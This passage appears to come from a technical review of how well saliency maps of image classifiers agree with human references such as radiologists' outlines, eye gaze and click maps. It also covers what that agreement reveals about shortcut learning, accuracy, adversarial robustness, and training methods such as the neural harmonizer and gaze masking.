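The map method can also cause a low score. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. A second group of radiologists outlined the same findings to give a human score. The best combination, Grad-CAM with DenseNet121, scored on average 26.6% below the second group on IoU and 29.4% below it on the pointing game.

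The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% below the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56% above theirs for consolidation, whose edges radiologists often draw differently from one another. Grad-CAM did worse when a finding was small, elongated or irregularly shaped.

Tubes and other support devices are the clearest example. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but its maps had an IoU of only 0.163 and a pointing game score of 0.357. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the maps' coarse grid caused the low agreement. The grid has 14×14 cells for an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels across. If a tube 20 pixels wide runs straight down a column of cells, a map that highlights exactly those cells has an IoU of 20/143, or 0.14. A network that relied only on the tube could therefore have an IoU as low as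 this one's.

That calculation shows that the grid could explain the low score, but the network might still have used something else to recognise patients with tubes. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could come from a bad model with a good map, a good model with a bad map, or a bad model with a bad map. They call the second case their "nightmare scenario" because it leads people to reject a model that works.

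How often a sound model scores low depends on how often the maps fail. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models use a shortcut outside the reference region and all score low, while the other 700 are sound and score low only if their maps are faulty. If half the sound models have faulty maps, 350 of them score low, and only 300 of the 650 low scores, or 46%, correctly indicate a shortcut. If a tenth have faulty maps, 300 of the 370 low scores, or 81%, are correct. Saporta and colleagues conclude that nobody should use saliency maps to judge which parts of an image a model relies on. Their evidence supports this best for small and thin findings, where the map's grid alone can produce a low score.

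Arun and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier with eight map methods. They scored the maps by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines saliency coverage (precision) and ground truth coverage (recall) at varying map thresholds into one number between 0 and 1. For comparison, they scored the average of all the reference maps in the training and validation data, which contains no information about the individual patient. They also scored networks trained directly on radiologists' outlines or boxes.

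| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Weakest method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average reference map | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image, did significantly better than the average reference map. But its maps changed too little when the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Some of its agreement with radiologists may therefore have come from how it groups pixels into regions.

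Maps can also change from one training run to the next. Arun and colleagues trained the same architecture twice and compared the two networks' maps using structural similarity. SmoothGrad's maps had a similarity of only 0.18 for pneumothorax and 0.27 for pneumonia. Adebayo and colleagues' study lacked this kind of baseline. It found a similarity of 0.39 between a shortcut model and a normal one on clean X-rays. Arun and colleagues' results suggest that this could be ordinary variation, although differences in scaling make the numbers hard to compare.

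Arun and colleagues did not rule out shortcuts either. They acknowledge that a classifier may use chest tubes, which can lie largely outside the outline of the pneumothorax. If the classifier relied on tubes outside the outline, a low score would correctly indicate a shortcut.

Some newer studies report much closer agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of 912 CT images had an average IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a pointing game score of 0.91. That score implies about 82 misses, but the paper reports only three to five cases in which the map missed a lesion or did not highlight it enough. Most of these lesions were faint or less than 3 mm across. A map that peaks just outside the outline counts as a miss in the pointing game, but a radiologist who sees the whole map may find it acceptable.

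*PulmoX-Net* (2026), a second recent study, illustrates that some warnings of shortcut learning are justified. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified chest X-rays. They judged that 95 matched the expected region at least partly and that nine showed attention driven by artefacts. At least four of the 100 maps must have done both, so a map could partly match the expected region and still show a possible shortcut.

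### Finding the right slice of a scan

CT and MRI scans consist of many slices, so a map has to highlight the right slice as well as the right place within it. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader et al., 2025) compared two networks on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. One was a three-dimensional version of ResNet-50, with maps produced by Grad-CAM. The other was a transformer that processes each slice separately and then combines the slices, with its attention weights used as the map. A radiologist who did not know which network had produced each map judged 50 maps from each network for each type of scan.

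| Scan | ResNet: AUC | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: lesion core | Transformer: AUC | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: lesion core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 0.91 | 23/50 | 0/50 | 0.94 | 40/50 | 26/50 |
| Chest CT | 0.92 | 14/50 | 0/50 | 0.95 | 49/50 | 28/50 |
| Knee MRI | 0.69 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 0.85 | 47/50 | 3/50 |

Of the 150 ResNet maps, 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. Yet the network had an AUC above 0.9 on two of the three types of scan, so it must have used some valid evidence. The grid may again explain the low agreement. Each breast scan had 32 slices. If the network shrinks depth by a factor of 32, as many image networks do with height and width, all the slices end up in a single layer of cells and Grad-CAM can't distinguish them.

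The transformer's maps were much better, with 136 of 150 on the right slice and 57 on the lesion core. Müller-Franzes and colleagues interpret this as a better explanation of the model. But they changed both the network and the map method, so the ratings can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could separate the two effects by applying the same method to both networks. Occlusion would work for this, and it doesn't rely on attention weights.

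The ratings can't rule out a shortcut in either network. ResNet's maps would look just as bad if it had used a feature of the scan unrelated to the lesion. The knee results warrant particular caution because ResNet's AUC and agreement were both low. The study also relied on a single radiologist's yes-or-no judgements.

### Where geneticists look

Gaze is an even less certain reference for what matters in an image. Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, showed 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians 16 photographs of faces for seven seconds each. Ten of the people pictured had a genetic condition. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the same conditions, then covered small squares of the image to map which parts it relied on.

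To make the comparison fair, the researchers subtracted each group's average gaze pattern, because people look at the eyes, nose and mouth of almost any face. They also trimmed the classifier's map until it covered about as much of the face as the gaze map. They left out one condition that the classifier hardly recognised, and for the other nine they used the gaze of clinicians who had correctly judged that the person had a genetic condition.

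The average IoU between clinicians and the classifier was 0.15, or 0.10 when the researchers kept only the areas of strongest attention. Between clinicians and non-clinicians, it was 0.47 and 0.34, respectively. The classifier agreed with the clinicians more than chance would predict. At the lower threshold, the maps each covered roughly 7% of the face, and two randomly placed maps of that size would have an expected IoU of about 0.07/(2 − 0.07), or 0.036.

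Several things could lower the agreement score even when the model uses no shortcut. Duong and colleagues note that an expert may recognise a key sign at once and then spend more time looking for subtler ones, so the expert may not look longest at the most useful feature. The clinicians and the classifier also had partly different tasks, because the classifier's map showed evidence for one specific condition, whereas the gaze data came from people who had recognised only that some condition was present. For 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, 21 of 22 clinicians recognised that the person was affected, but only three named the syndrome.

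Duong and colleagues conclude that people and the classifier examine faces differently, which doesn't make either wrong. Their comparison can't rule out a shortcut, such as a difference in how affected and unaffected people were photographed. The classifier separated affected from unaffected people perfectly on the 16 photographs, but a test that small is weak evidence of how well it would do on photographs from elsewhere.

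### Penalties for using part of the region

Even with a complete reference and an accurate map, a model that needs only some of the evidence gets a lower IoU, such as one that recognises a horse by its head alone. Saporta and colleagues show a map for fluid around the lung that had an IoU of only 0.078, although its peak was inside the radiologists' outline. In the reverse case, a radiologist's outline of a widened area around the heart had an IoU of 0.682 with the reference, but the single point the radiologist chose as most representative fell outside the reference.

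Adding missing evidence to the reference can lower agreement further. Bang and colleagues measured an average IoU of 0.31 for smile classifier A when they used the mouth as the reference. When they used the skin of the whole face instead, the average IoU for the same network and maps dropped to 0.13, even though nearly every peak fell inside the region.

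## Agreement, accuracy and robustness across many models

One model's low agreement score can have many causes, so researchers have also compared large numbers of models to see whether those that agree more with people tend to rely less on shortcuts. Because nobody knows every cue that hundreds of networks use, these studies rely on indirect measures, mainly accuracy and resistance to small image changes designed to fool the model.

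### Accuracy on ImageNet

In their 2022 study, Fel and colleagues also plotted 84 networks' agreement with the ClickMe maps against their accuracy on ImageNet. They again measured agreement as the rank correlation with the players' maps, divided by 0.66, the correlation between two groups of players.

DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had the highest agreement, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate, classified 85.8% of the pictures correctly but had an agreement of only 22%. BagNet33, which classifies a picture from small patches, had the same agreement and an accuracy of 63%, so the score could not distinguish it from ConvNext even though it made more than twice as many errors. The same trade-off appeared with 200 click maps from the earlier game that paired two human players.

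Fel and colleagues suggest that networks may have become better than people at this task by using evidence people miss, or that they may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. Agreement scores can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because in both cases the map would fall outside the places people clicked. Another possibility is that the gradient became a worse map of what the newer networks use.

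### Networks trained to match the clicks

Fel and colleagues also built the *neural harmonizer*, a training method that rewards a network for having a gradient map like the human one. If $M$ is the model map and $H$ the click map, training minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert z(\mathcal{P}_i(M))^+ - z(\mathcal{P}_i(H))^+\big\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2.$$

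The function $\mathcal{P}_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of $N$ resolutions, and $z$ rescales it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign sets negative values to zero. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong classifications, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_j$ small.

This comparison counts only the above-average parts of each map, so a cue that contributes a little everywhere, like the scanner texture in the earlier example, could escape the penalty.

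Harmonised networks avoided the trade-off between agreement and accuracy. A vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 gained agreement but hardly any accuracy. The researchers report checking that their training recipe without the harmonizer matched published accuracy for VGG16 and ResNet50, but the recipe might explain some of the transformer's gain in accuracy.

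The transformer cannot have reached 72.6% just by learning where people usually click, because the average click map scored below 38%. But it was trained on ClickMe maps of other pictures, so its high score on ClickMe is unsurprising.

Fel and colleagues ran a separate, more informative experiment. They showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important parts visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. They then compared how accuracy rose for people and for networks as more parts became visible. The harmonised transformer matched people better than an ordinary one did, although it had not been trained on this task. Among the ordinary networks, BagNet33 came closest to people despite its mediocre map agreement, so using the same places as people is evidently different from using them in the same way.

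### Later networks

The decline continued in a larger set of networks. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) evaluated hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library of image models. On a version of ImageNet that five people had also labelled, 111 networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. Agreement with ClickMe was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet, one trained on images altered to fool it, and much lower for more accurate networks.

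Training data and training method helped to explain differences in agreement among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. A developer choosing among accurate networks would therefore learn little about their agreement from how they were trained.

Linsley and colleagues conclude that newer networks rely on features such as background textures and even labels in the image. Their example maps of an ordinary transformer highlight watermarks and backgrounds. This is reason to suspect that the model relies on them, but confirming it would require removing the watermark and checking whether the output changes, as in the horse study.

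The best score also depends on details of the comparison. Linsley and colleagues report that the top network captured about half of the variance in the human maps, which would mean a correlation of about 0.7. A different network had the top score in the 2022 study, at 38%, although that study also included adversarially trained networks. The 2025 study smoothed the gradients, which may explain part of the difference, but the studies also tested different sets of networks. The networks that exceeded human accuracy belonged to the EVA family, whose EVA-02 came out in 2023, so the decline may not extend to more recent models.

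### Boxes, transformers and transfer

Bang and colleagues surveyed 195 ImageNet networks with 1 to 200 million parameters, using the boxes around the objects as the reference. IoU with these boxes ranged from 0 to 0.2 for gradients, and from 0.1 to 0.6 for Grad-CAM on the 150 networks with convolutional layers.

Much of that difference could come from the thresholds. The gradient threshold of one standard deviation above the mean keeps about 16% of the image if the values follow a bell curve. Suppose the box covers 60% of the image, in line with the chance level that Nishankar and colleagues found. If all the selected pixels lie inside the box, IoU is only 0.16/0.60, or 0.27. If they are scattered at random, it is

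$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.16}{0.6 + 0.16 - 0.6 \times 0.16} = 0.14.$$

Perfect and random maps would then differ by just 0.13, so a gradient IoU of 0.2 may be better than it looks.

Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues attribute this partly to the patches transformers use, which make the gradient maps highlight rectangular blocks. They conclude that the two types of network's scores are not directly comparable. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that transformers rely on worse features.

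The survey included accurate networks with low agreement as well as inaccurate ones with high agreement. Agreement also did not predict how well a network's features transferred to CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The researchers measured transfer by fitting a simple classifier to the network's features using one example per category. They suggest that agreement may not predict generalisation, or that good localisation may not matter for small pictures that usually contain a single object.

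The second reading is plausible, and the test has another problem. Learning new categories from one example requires useful features, but it doesn't necessarily break a correlation that the network exploited on ImageNet. A network could transfer well and still use grass to recognise horses.

*Shared Interest...Sometimes* (Morrison, Mehra and Perer, 2023) tested whether the choice of map method changes the ranking of architectures. It compared maps from four networks with human attention masks for 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average IoU.

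| Network | Type | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.079 | 0.264 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.082 | 0.101 |

Swin came last with XRAI and first with Grad-CAM. Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks agree with people more than transformers do under XRAI, and less under Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM claim is too strong, because CaiT came last with that method and the two transformers averaged 0.18, while the convolutional networks averaged 0.20. Swin's lead over ResNet-101 was also not statistically significant. But Swin's position changed enough to show that a ranking from one map method may not hold for another. Morrison and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

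### Resistance to adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack slightly changes an image's pixels and is designed to make a network give a different answer. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each network and picture, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer. They used the average size of these changes as each network's tolerance, and correlated the pattern of each change with the picture's ClickMe map. A small attack mostly follows the gradient, so this correlation is close to an agreement score for a gradient map.

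More accurate networks tolerated larger changes (rank correlation 0.70), but the attacks on them matched people's clicks less well (−0.53). The average correlation between attacks and clicks was −0.15 for the most accurate network (89.6% accuracy on ImageNet) and 0.38 for MixNet-L (79.0%). Transformers tolerated larger changes than convolutional networks, but attacks on them matched the clicks less well. Among ordinary networks, higher agreement therefore tended to go with lower robustness.

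Networks with special training did not fit this pattern. Adversarially trained networks combined high tolerance with moderate agreement, but were less accurate. Attacks on harmonised networks matched the clicks better than attacks on any other networks. A harmonised ResNet50 had a lower tolerance than an adversarially trained one (14.69 compared with 23.95), but its accuracy was 14% higher.

The tolerance figures may be too high because the attack took only three steps. A stronger attack might find smaller changes that work, and might do so more easily for some networks than for others.

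### Agreement without human maps

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, obtained high agreement without using any human maps in training. A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le \lVert x - z \rVert$$

for every pair of images $x$ and $z$. The output can never change by more than the image does. If the sign of $f(x)$ determines the class, an attack has to change the image by at least $|f(x)|$, which guarantees a certain robustness.

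The researchers trained such networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The loss pushes the average outputs for two classes as far apart as the slope limit allows. They proved that, for an ideal solution with well-separated classes, the gradient points to the nearest image on the boundary between the classes. In that case, the gradient shows how to change an image from one class to the other.

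On ImageNet, the gradient maps of Serrurier and colleagues' networks agreed with ClickMe more than those of a harmonised ResNet50 did. The standard version of their network had an accuracy of 67%, compared with 75% for an ordinary ResNet50, and a version with twice as many parameters reached 70%. They take the high agreement as a sign that their networks are less prone to spurious correlations.

But the constraint may improve the map without changing what the network relies on. Take a single pixel $x$ and the function

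$$f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + \cos(1000x).$$

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.001, yet it makes the gradient vary between 0 and 2. A network with such ripples at every pixel could have a gradient map that looks like noise, even if it used the same evidence as a smooth network. The optimal-transport loss discourages ripples because it rewards using all the permitted slope to separate the classes.

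Serrurier and colleagues' results support this explanation. Gradient maps on ImageNet had a faithfulness correlation of 0.240 for the constrained network and 0.004 for the ordinary one when random noise replaced the pixels, and 0.147 and 0.049 when zeros replaced them. If the ordinary network's map hardly reflects what the network uses, the map's poor agreement with people is weak evidence of a shortcut. The same doubt applies to the falling agreement in the 2022 study, which used plain gradients throughout.

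### Similar brains, similar errors

Studies often test how human-like a network is without measuring map agreement, which compares locations in an image. Some test how well a network's internal activity predicts the responses of neurons. Others test whether networks and people misclassify the same pictures, or whether they choose the same odd one out of three.

A network can score well on one alignment measure and badly on another. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared many such measures on 42 networks. The agreement scores from Fel and colleagues' study did not correlate significantly with any other measure. With 42 networks and a correction for multiple comparisons, a correlation had to be about 0.5 to be significant, so moderate correlations may exist, but map agreement can't replace the other measures.

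The trends over time differ too. Linsley and colleagues' 2025 paper cites evidence that networks' errors came to resemble people's as accuracy rose, even as the maps became less alike. It also reports that networks predicted monkey neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, but worse as it rose further. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), by contrast, found that similarity to brain activity consistently rose with performance.

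In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) examined whether human-like networks are more robust. They tested 118 networks with AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks, and compared the results with the networks' scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. Average similarity to neural activity explained at most 13% of the variance in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and only for the weakest attack. Performance on engineering tasks explained up to 27%, but those tasks measure how well a network copes with changes such as reduced contrast, not how closely it resembles people.

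Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those of texture and shape. On several of these, a network scores higher if it classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. Searching 106 benchmarks will turn up some strong correlations by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the strongest ones involve related benchmarks. Shape and texture often occupy the same part of the picture, so even a real link between shape preference and robustness would not show that map agreement predicts robustness.

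### Why these correlations do not show that agreement makes a model robust

Training can affect agreement and robustness separately. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool and may also smooth its gradient, which would raise its agreement score even if agreement did not improve robustness. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites evidence that robust networks may not use human-like features unless researchers explicitly train them to.

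Mixing architectures can even reverse a relationship. In this invented example, the network with higher agreement is also more tolerant within each type:

| Network | Agreement | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional A | 0.2 | 1 |
| Convolutional B | 0.3 | 2 |
| Transformer A | 0.0 | 4 |
| Transformer B | 0.1 | 5 |

The correlation across all four, however, is −0.71. The attack study found the same kind of difference between the two types, so its overall correlations cannot show how agreement and robustness relate within each type. Patch artefacts could also explain some of the transformers' low agreement.

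Accurate networks also tend to have more parameters, more training data and larger input images. Input size alone can raise measured tolerance. The attack study measured the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so changing every pixel by the same amount gives a total 1.5 times as large on a 336×336 image as on a 224×224 one. Input size is probably not the main reason for the rise in tolerance, since the study found a similar correlation (0.72) when it measured only the largest change to any pixel. Many networks in these collections are also variants of one another, so the 283 networks provide less independent evidence than 283 unrelated networks would.

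Harmonised networks are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers deliberately changed how well the networks' maps agreed with the human maps. But the harmonizer acts on the gradient, which the attacks also use, so it may make a network more robust by smoothing its gradient, whether or not the human maps mark the right evidence.

A network that resists attack may also rely on a shortcut. Suppose one network recognises horses by a large, high-contrast copyright tag and another by fine details of the head. Small changes to the pixels can blur the details but can't hide the tag, so the first network may be more robust, even though it would fail on horses without a tag. To test whether agreement predicts reliance on a shortcut, researchers would have to plant the same shortcut in the training data of many networks and measure how strongly each one relied on it.

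## Training a model to match the human reference

A developer who suspects a shortcut can try to remove it by training the model to agree with the human reference. Some methods add a penalty to the training objective for poor agreement between the model's attention map and the reference, while others hide the parts of the image that experts did not look at. These methods directly change only the map or the input, so researchers have to test separately whether the model relies less on the shortcut.

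### Penalising gradients outside the reference region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty on gradients in the wrong place. An annotator first marks the pixels that should not matter. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is marked in this way and 0 otherwise. Let $y_{nk}$ be 1 if the image belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the predicted probability of that class. Training minimises

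$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,$$

where the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small. If the annotator marks everything outside the reference region, the "right reasons" term penalises any gradient there.

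Ross and colleagues found that the penalty worked best with logarithms of the probabilities. The two-class case suggests why. If $p$ is the probability of one class and $z$ is the score that determines it, the penalised gradient is $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x$, while the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x$. At $p = 0.99$ the factors are −0.98 and 0.0099, so a penalty on the probability would almost vanish once the network was confident, even if its confidence came from a shortcut.

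The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging them on relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. Pixels marked irrelevant stay in the image because annotators make mistakes, and the network can still use a wrongly marked pixel despite the penalty if doing so improves its predictions enough.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. They report that the penalty overcame this problem. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the network's reliance on the square, because the shade no longer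 predicted the digit in the test images.

They also made 5×5-pixel images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the corners and one based on the middle of the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule until the researchers penalised gradients in the corners. Switching rules took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them. With weaker penalties or fewer annotations, the networks often used both rules, so a training method can reduce reliance on a shortcut without removing it.

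A developer who has no annotations can train a series of networks, penalising each new one for gradients in the places where the earlier networks' gradients were largest. On the tiny images, the second network learned the other rule. An expert then has to decide which network uses valid evidence, and can do so only if the maps show the difference.

### Matching whole maps and hiding unviewed patches

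Other methods train for agreement inside the reference region as well. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(M, H),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the model map $M$ and the reference map $H$. The neural harmonizer is one example. Such a loss also penalises a model for using only part of the reference region, so it would push a classifier that recognises horses by the head to use the flank too. Both kinds of loss push a model away from valid evidence that the annotators left out.

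Another method is to mask parts of the input image. *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) divides each medical image into 196 patches and keeps the 49 that a radiologist looked at most. To preserve information about the whole image, it adds the original content of all the patches back before the transformer's last layer. The model can therefore still use a shortcut such as a hospital tag, because the class token can collect information from the tag in that layer.

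On INbreast, a collection of mammograms, gaze masking raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 83.1% to 92.8%. The test set was a fifth of 416 image crops, or about 83, so the model classified eight more crops correctly. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.6%, but AUC fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.741.

The training and test images came from the same collections, so a shortcut could help on both. Ma and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps by eye to show that they had removed shortcuts, and judged that masking had improved the maps in 264 of 410 mammogram cases. But the masked transformer had processed mainly the patches that the radiologist looked at, so its maps were likely to shift toward those patches anyway.

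*Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022), by many of the same researchers, used a model to predict gaze, because recording it is slow. It also included a control with randomly placed masks. The table gives the results on INbreast. The last column is the share of images on which Grad-CAM highlighted something the researchers considered unrelated to the image's category.

| Patches kept | Accuracy | Maps judged to show a shortcut |
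|---|---|---|
| All | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Most viewed by the radiologist | 94.0% | 37.5% |
| Highest predicted gaze | 94.0% | 38.3% |
| Random | 90.4% | 54.1% |

Choosing patches by gaze gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random, but on a test set of this size the difference is three crops. The ordinary transformer reached 91.6% here, compared with 83.1% in the gaze-masking study. Against this baseline, that study's 92.8% would have been a gain of one crop, though the two studies may have trained and divided the data differently.

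On photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, masking by predicted gaze lowered the small transformer's accuracy from 95.1% to 94.8%. The researchers attribute the ordinary transformer's higher accuracy to shortcuts, such as recognising skyscrapers by the sky. But they count higher accuracy on other collections as a success for masking, so they could read either result as support for their method. Testing both models on photographs of skyscrapers without sky would be fairer.

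### Why a training target is a weaker test

Training can change a network's maps while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. An agreement score is therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts when the model was trained to raise it. The score may have risen because the network stopped using the shortcut, or because the map stopped showing it.

The gradient penalty can miss a shortcut, because a network can rely on a copyright tag without having a gradient there. If the score changes only while the tag is faint, and every training image has either no tag or a clear one, the gradient at the tag is zero on all of them. The penalty there is then also zero, so the network can keep relying on the tag. It therefore helps to evaluate the trained model with a different map method, such as integrated gradients starting from an image without the tag.

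Training a model to match the human reference can make a high score less informative about whether the model uses valid evidence. Suppose that 90% of sound models and 10% of shortcut models score high before training. A high score is then 9 times as likely from a sound model as from a shortcut model. If training raises these figures to 95% and 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2. These numbers are invented, but the ratio falls whenever training increases the share of high scorers by a larger proportion among models that still use the shortcut than among sound models.

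Agreement with the human reference can rise even when training does not target it. Akter and colleagues trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour while keeping its Grad-CAM maps consistent. If they flipped or cropped a scan, its map had to match the original map, flipped or cropped the same way. They used the tumour outlines only for evaluation. The table compares the results with ordinary training. IROF is a faithfulness measure that removes whole regions of the image instead of single pixels.

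| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Relevance mass | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps highlighted the tumour more often, but the three faithfulness measures gave mixed results. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not count as better faithfulness. Even a clear gain in faithfulness would have shown only that the maps described the network better, not that the network relied on the tumour.

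Akter and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy and the choice of slice. A network that used the surrounding anatomy could still satisfy the consistency loss, because the anatomy flips along with the scan. The study does not establish whether either network used the anatomy in this way.

### Random cues work as well as human ones

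The strongest evidence against crediting the human reference for gains comes from visual question answering, in which models answer questions about pictures. These models often learn to answer from the question alone. If the answer to most training questions that begin "What sport" is "tennis", a model can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 benchmark exposes this shortcut by making the typical answers to such questions differ between the training and test sets.

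Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on this benchmark by training models to base their answers on the regions that people considered relevant. HINT trains a model so that its gradients rank regions as people did. SCR penalises a model if a correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated both methods with deliberately useless cues about which regions mattered. The table gives test-set accuracy, averaged over five runs.

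| Regions that the model learned to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant according to people | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points between models trained on human, irrelevant and random cues, and the differences were not statistically significant. These models also mostly got the same questions right. Shrestha and colleagues then tried a penalty that did not use the picture. It pushed the scores of all answers, correct or not, towards zero. With the penalty applied to just 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

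They conclude that the methods work by making the model fit the training answers less closely. With HINT and human cues, accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a related benchmark where the typical answers stay the same, test accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that really used the picture would not lose so much accuracy in training. That argument is weaker than their experiment with random cues, because a model that gives up a shortcut should lose some accuracy where the shortcut works. The experiment shows that pointing the model to the right regions did not make it give up the shortcut.

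The human cues did improve agreement. Models trained on them were more likely than those trained on other cues to be most sensitive to one of the three regions that people considered most relevant. But this was true for only 29.8% of correct answers with HINT and 19.8% with SCR. Despite the better agreement, these models relied on the typical answers no less than models trained on random cues did.

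*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests don't show what good cues could achieve. These models work from a list of detected objects, and for many questions that list lacks the information needed to answer. The cues can also be noisy. In GQA, another collection of questions, matching objects to the reference by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked 2.6, so more than half of the objects in the reference were irrelevant.

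Human cues may therefore still help in some cases. But the original claim for HINT and SCR remains unsupported, since random cues were enough to produce their gains.

### Gaze from one reader and from several

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of gaze-guided training in medicine, has no such control. It used gaze recordings from five radiologists and three trainee radiologists, who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For each reading, the researchers made a copy of the X-ray in which the areas the reader had not looked at faded to black. They trained networks on these copies to grade the severity of lung disease from 0 to 3, then froze the main part of each network and trained a new final part on the original X-rays.

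They trained 910 networks, one for each combination of seven architectures, ten random seeds and 13 configurations. One configuration used no gaze data, eight used one reader's gaze and four pooled the gaze of several readers. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the networks trained without gaze. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each grade, then averages over the four grades. The last two columns give the change in AUC on X-rays from two other collections, where the task was only to separate normal from abnormal images.

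| Gaze from | Masked copies | Macro F1 | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average) | 680–720 | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | 3,541 | +5.33 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight | 5,685 | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Gaze masks from every pooled group of readers improved macro F1 significantly, but no single reader's masks did. One reader's masks kept only about a fifth of the image on average, so they probably hid useful evidence that another reader's masks would have kept. Kittisut and colleagues conclude that gaze helps when it comes from several people and that three readers provide most of the benefit.

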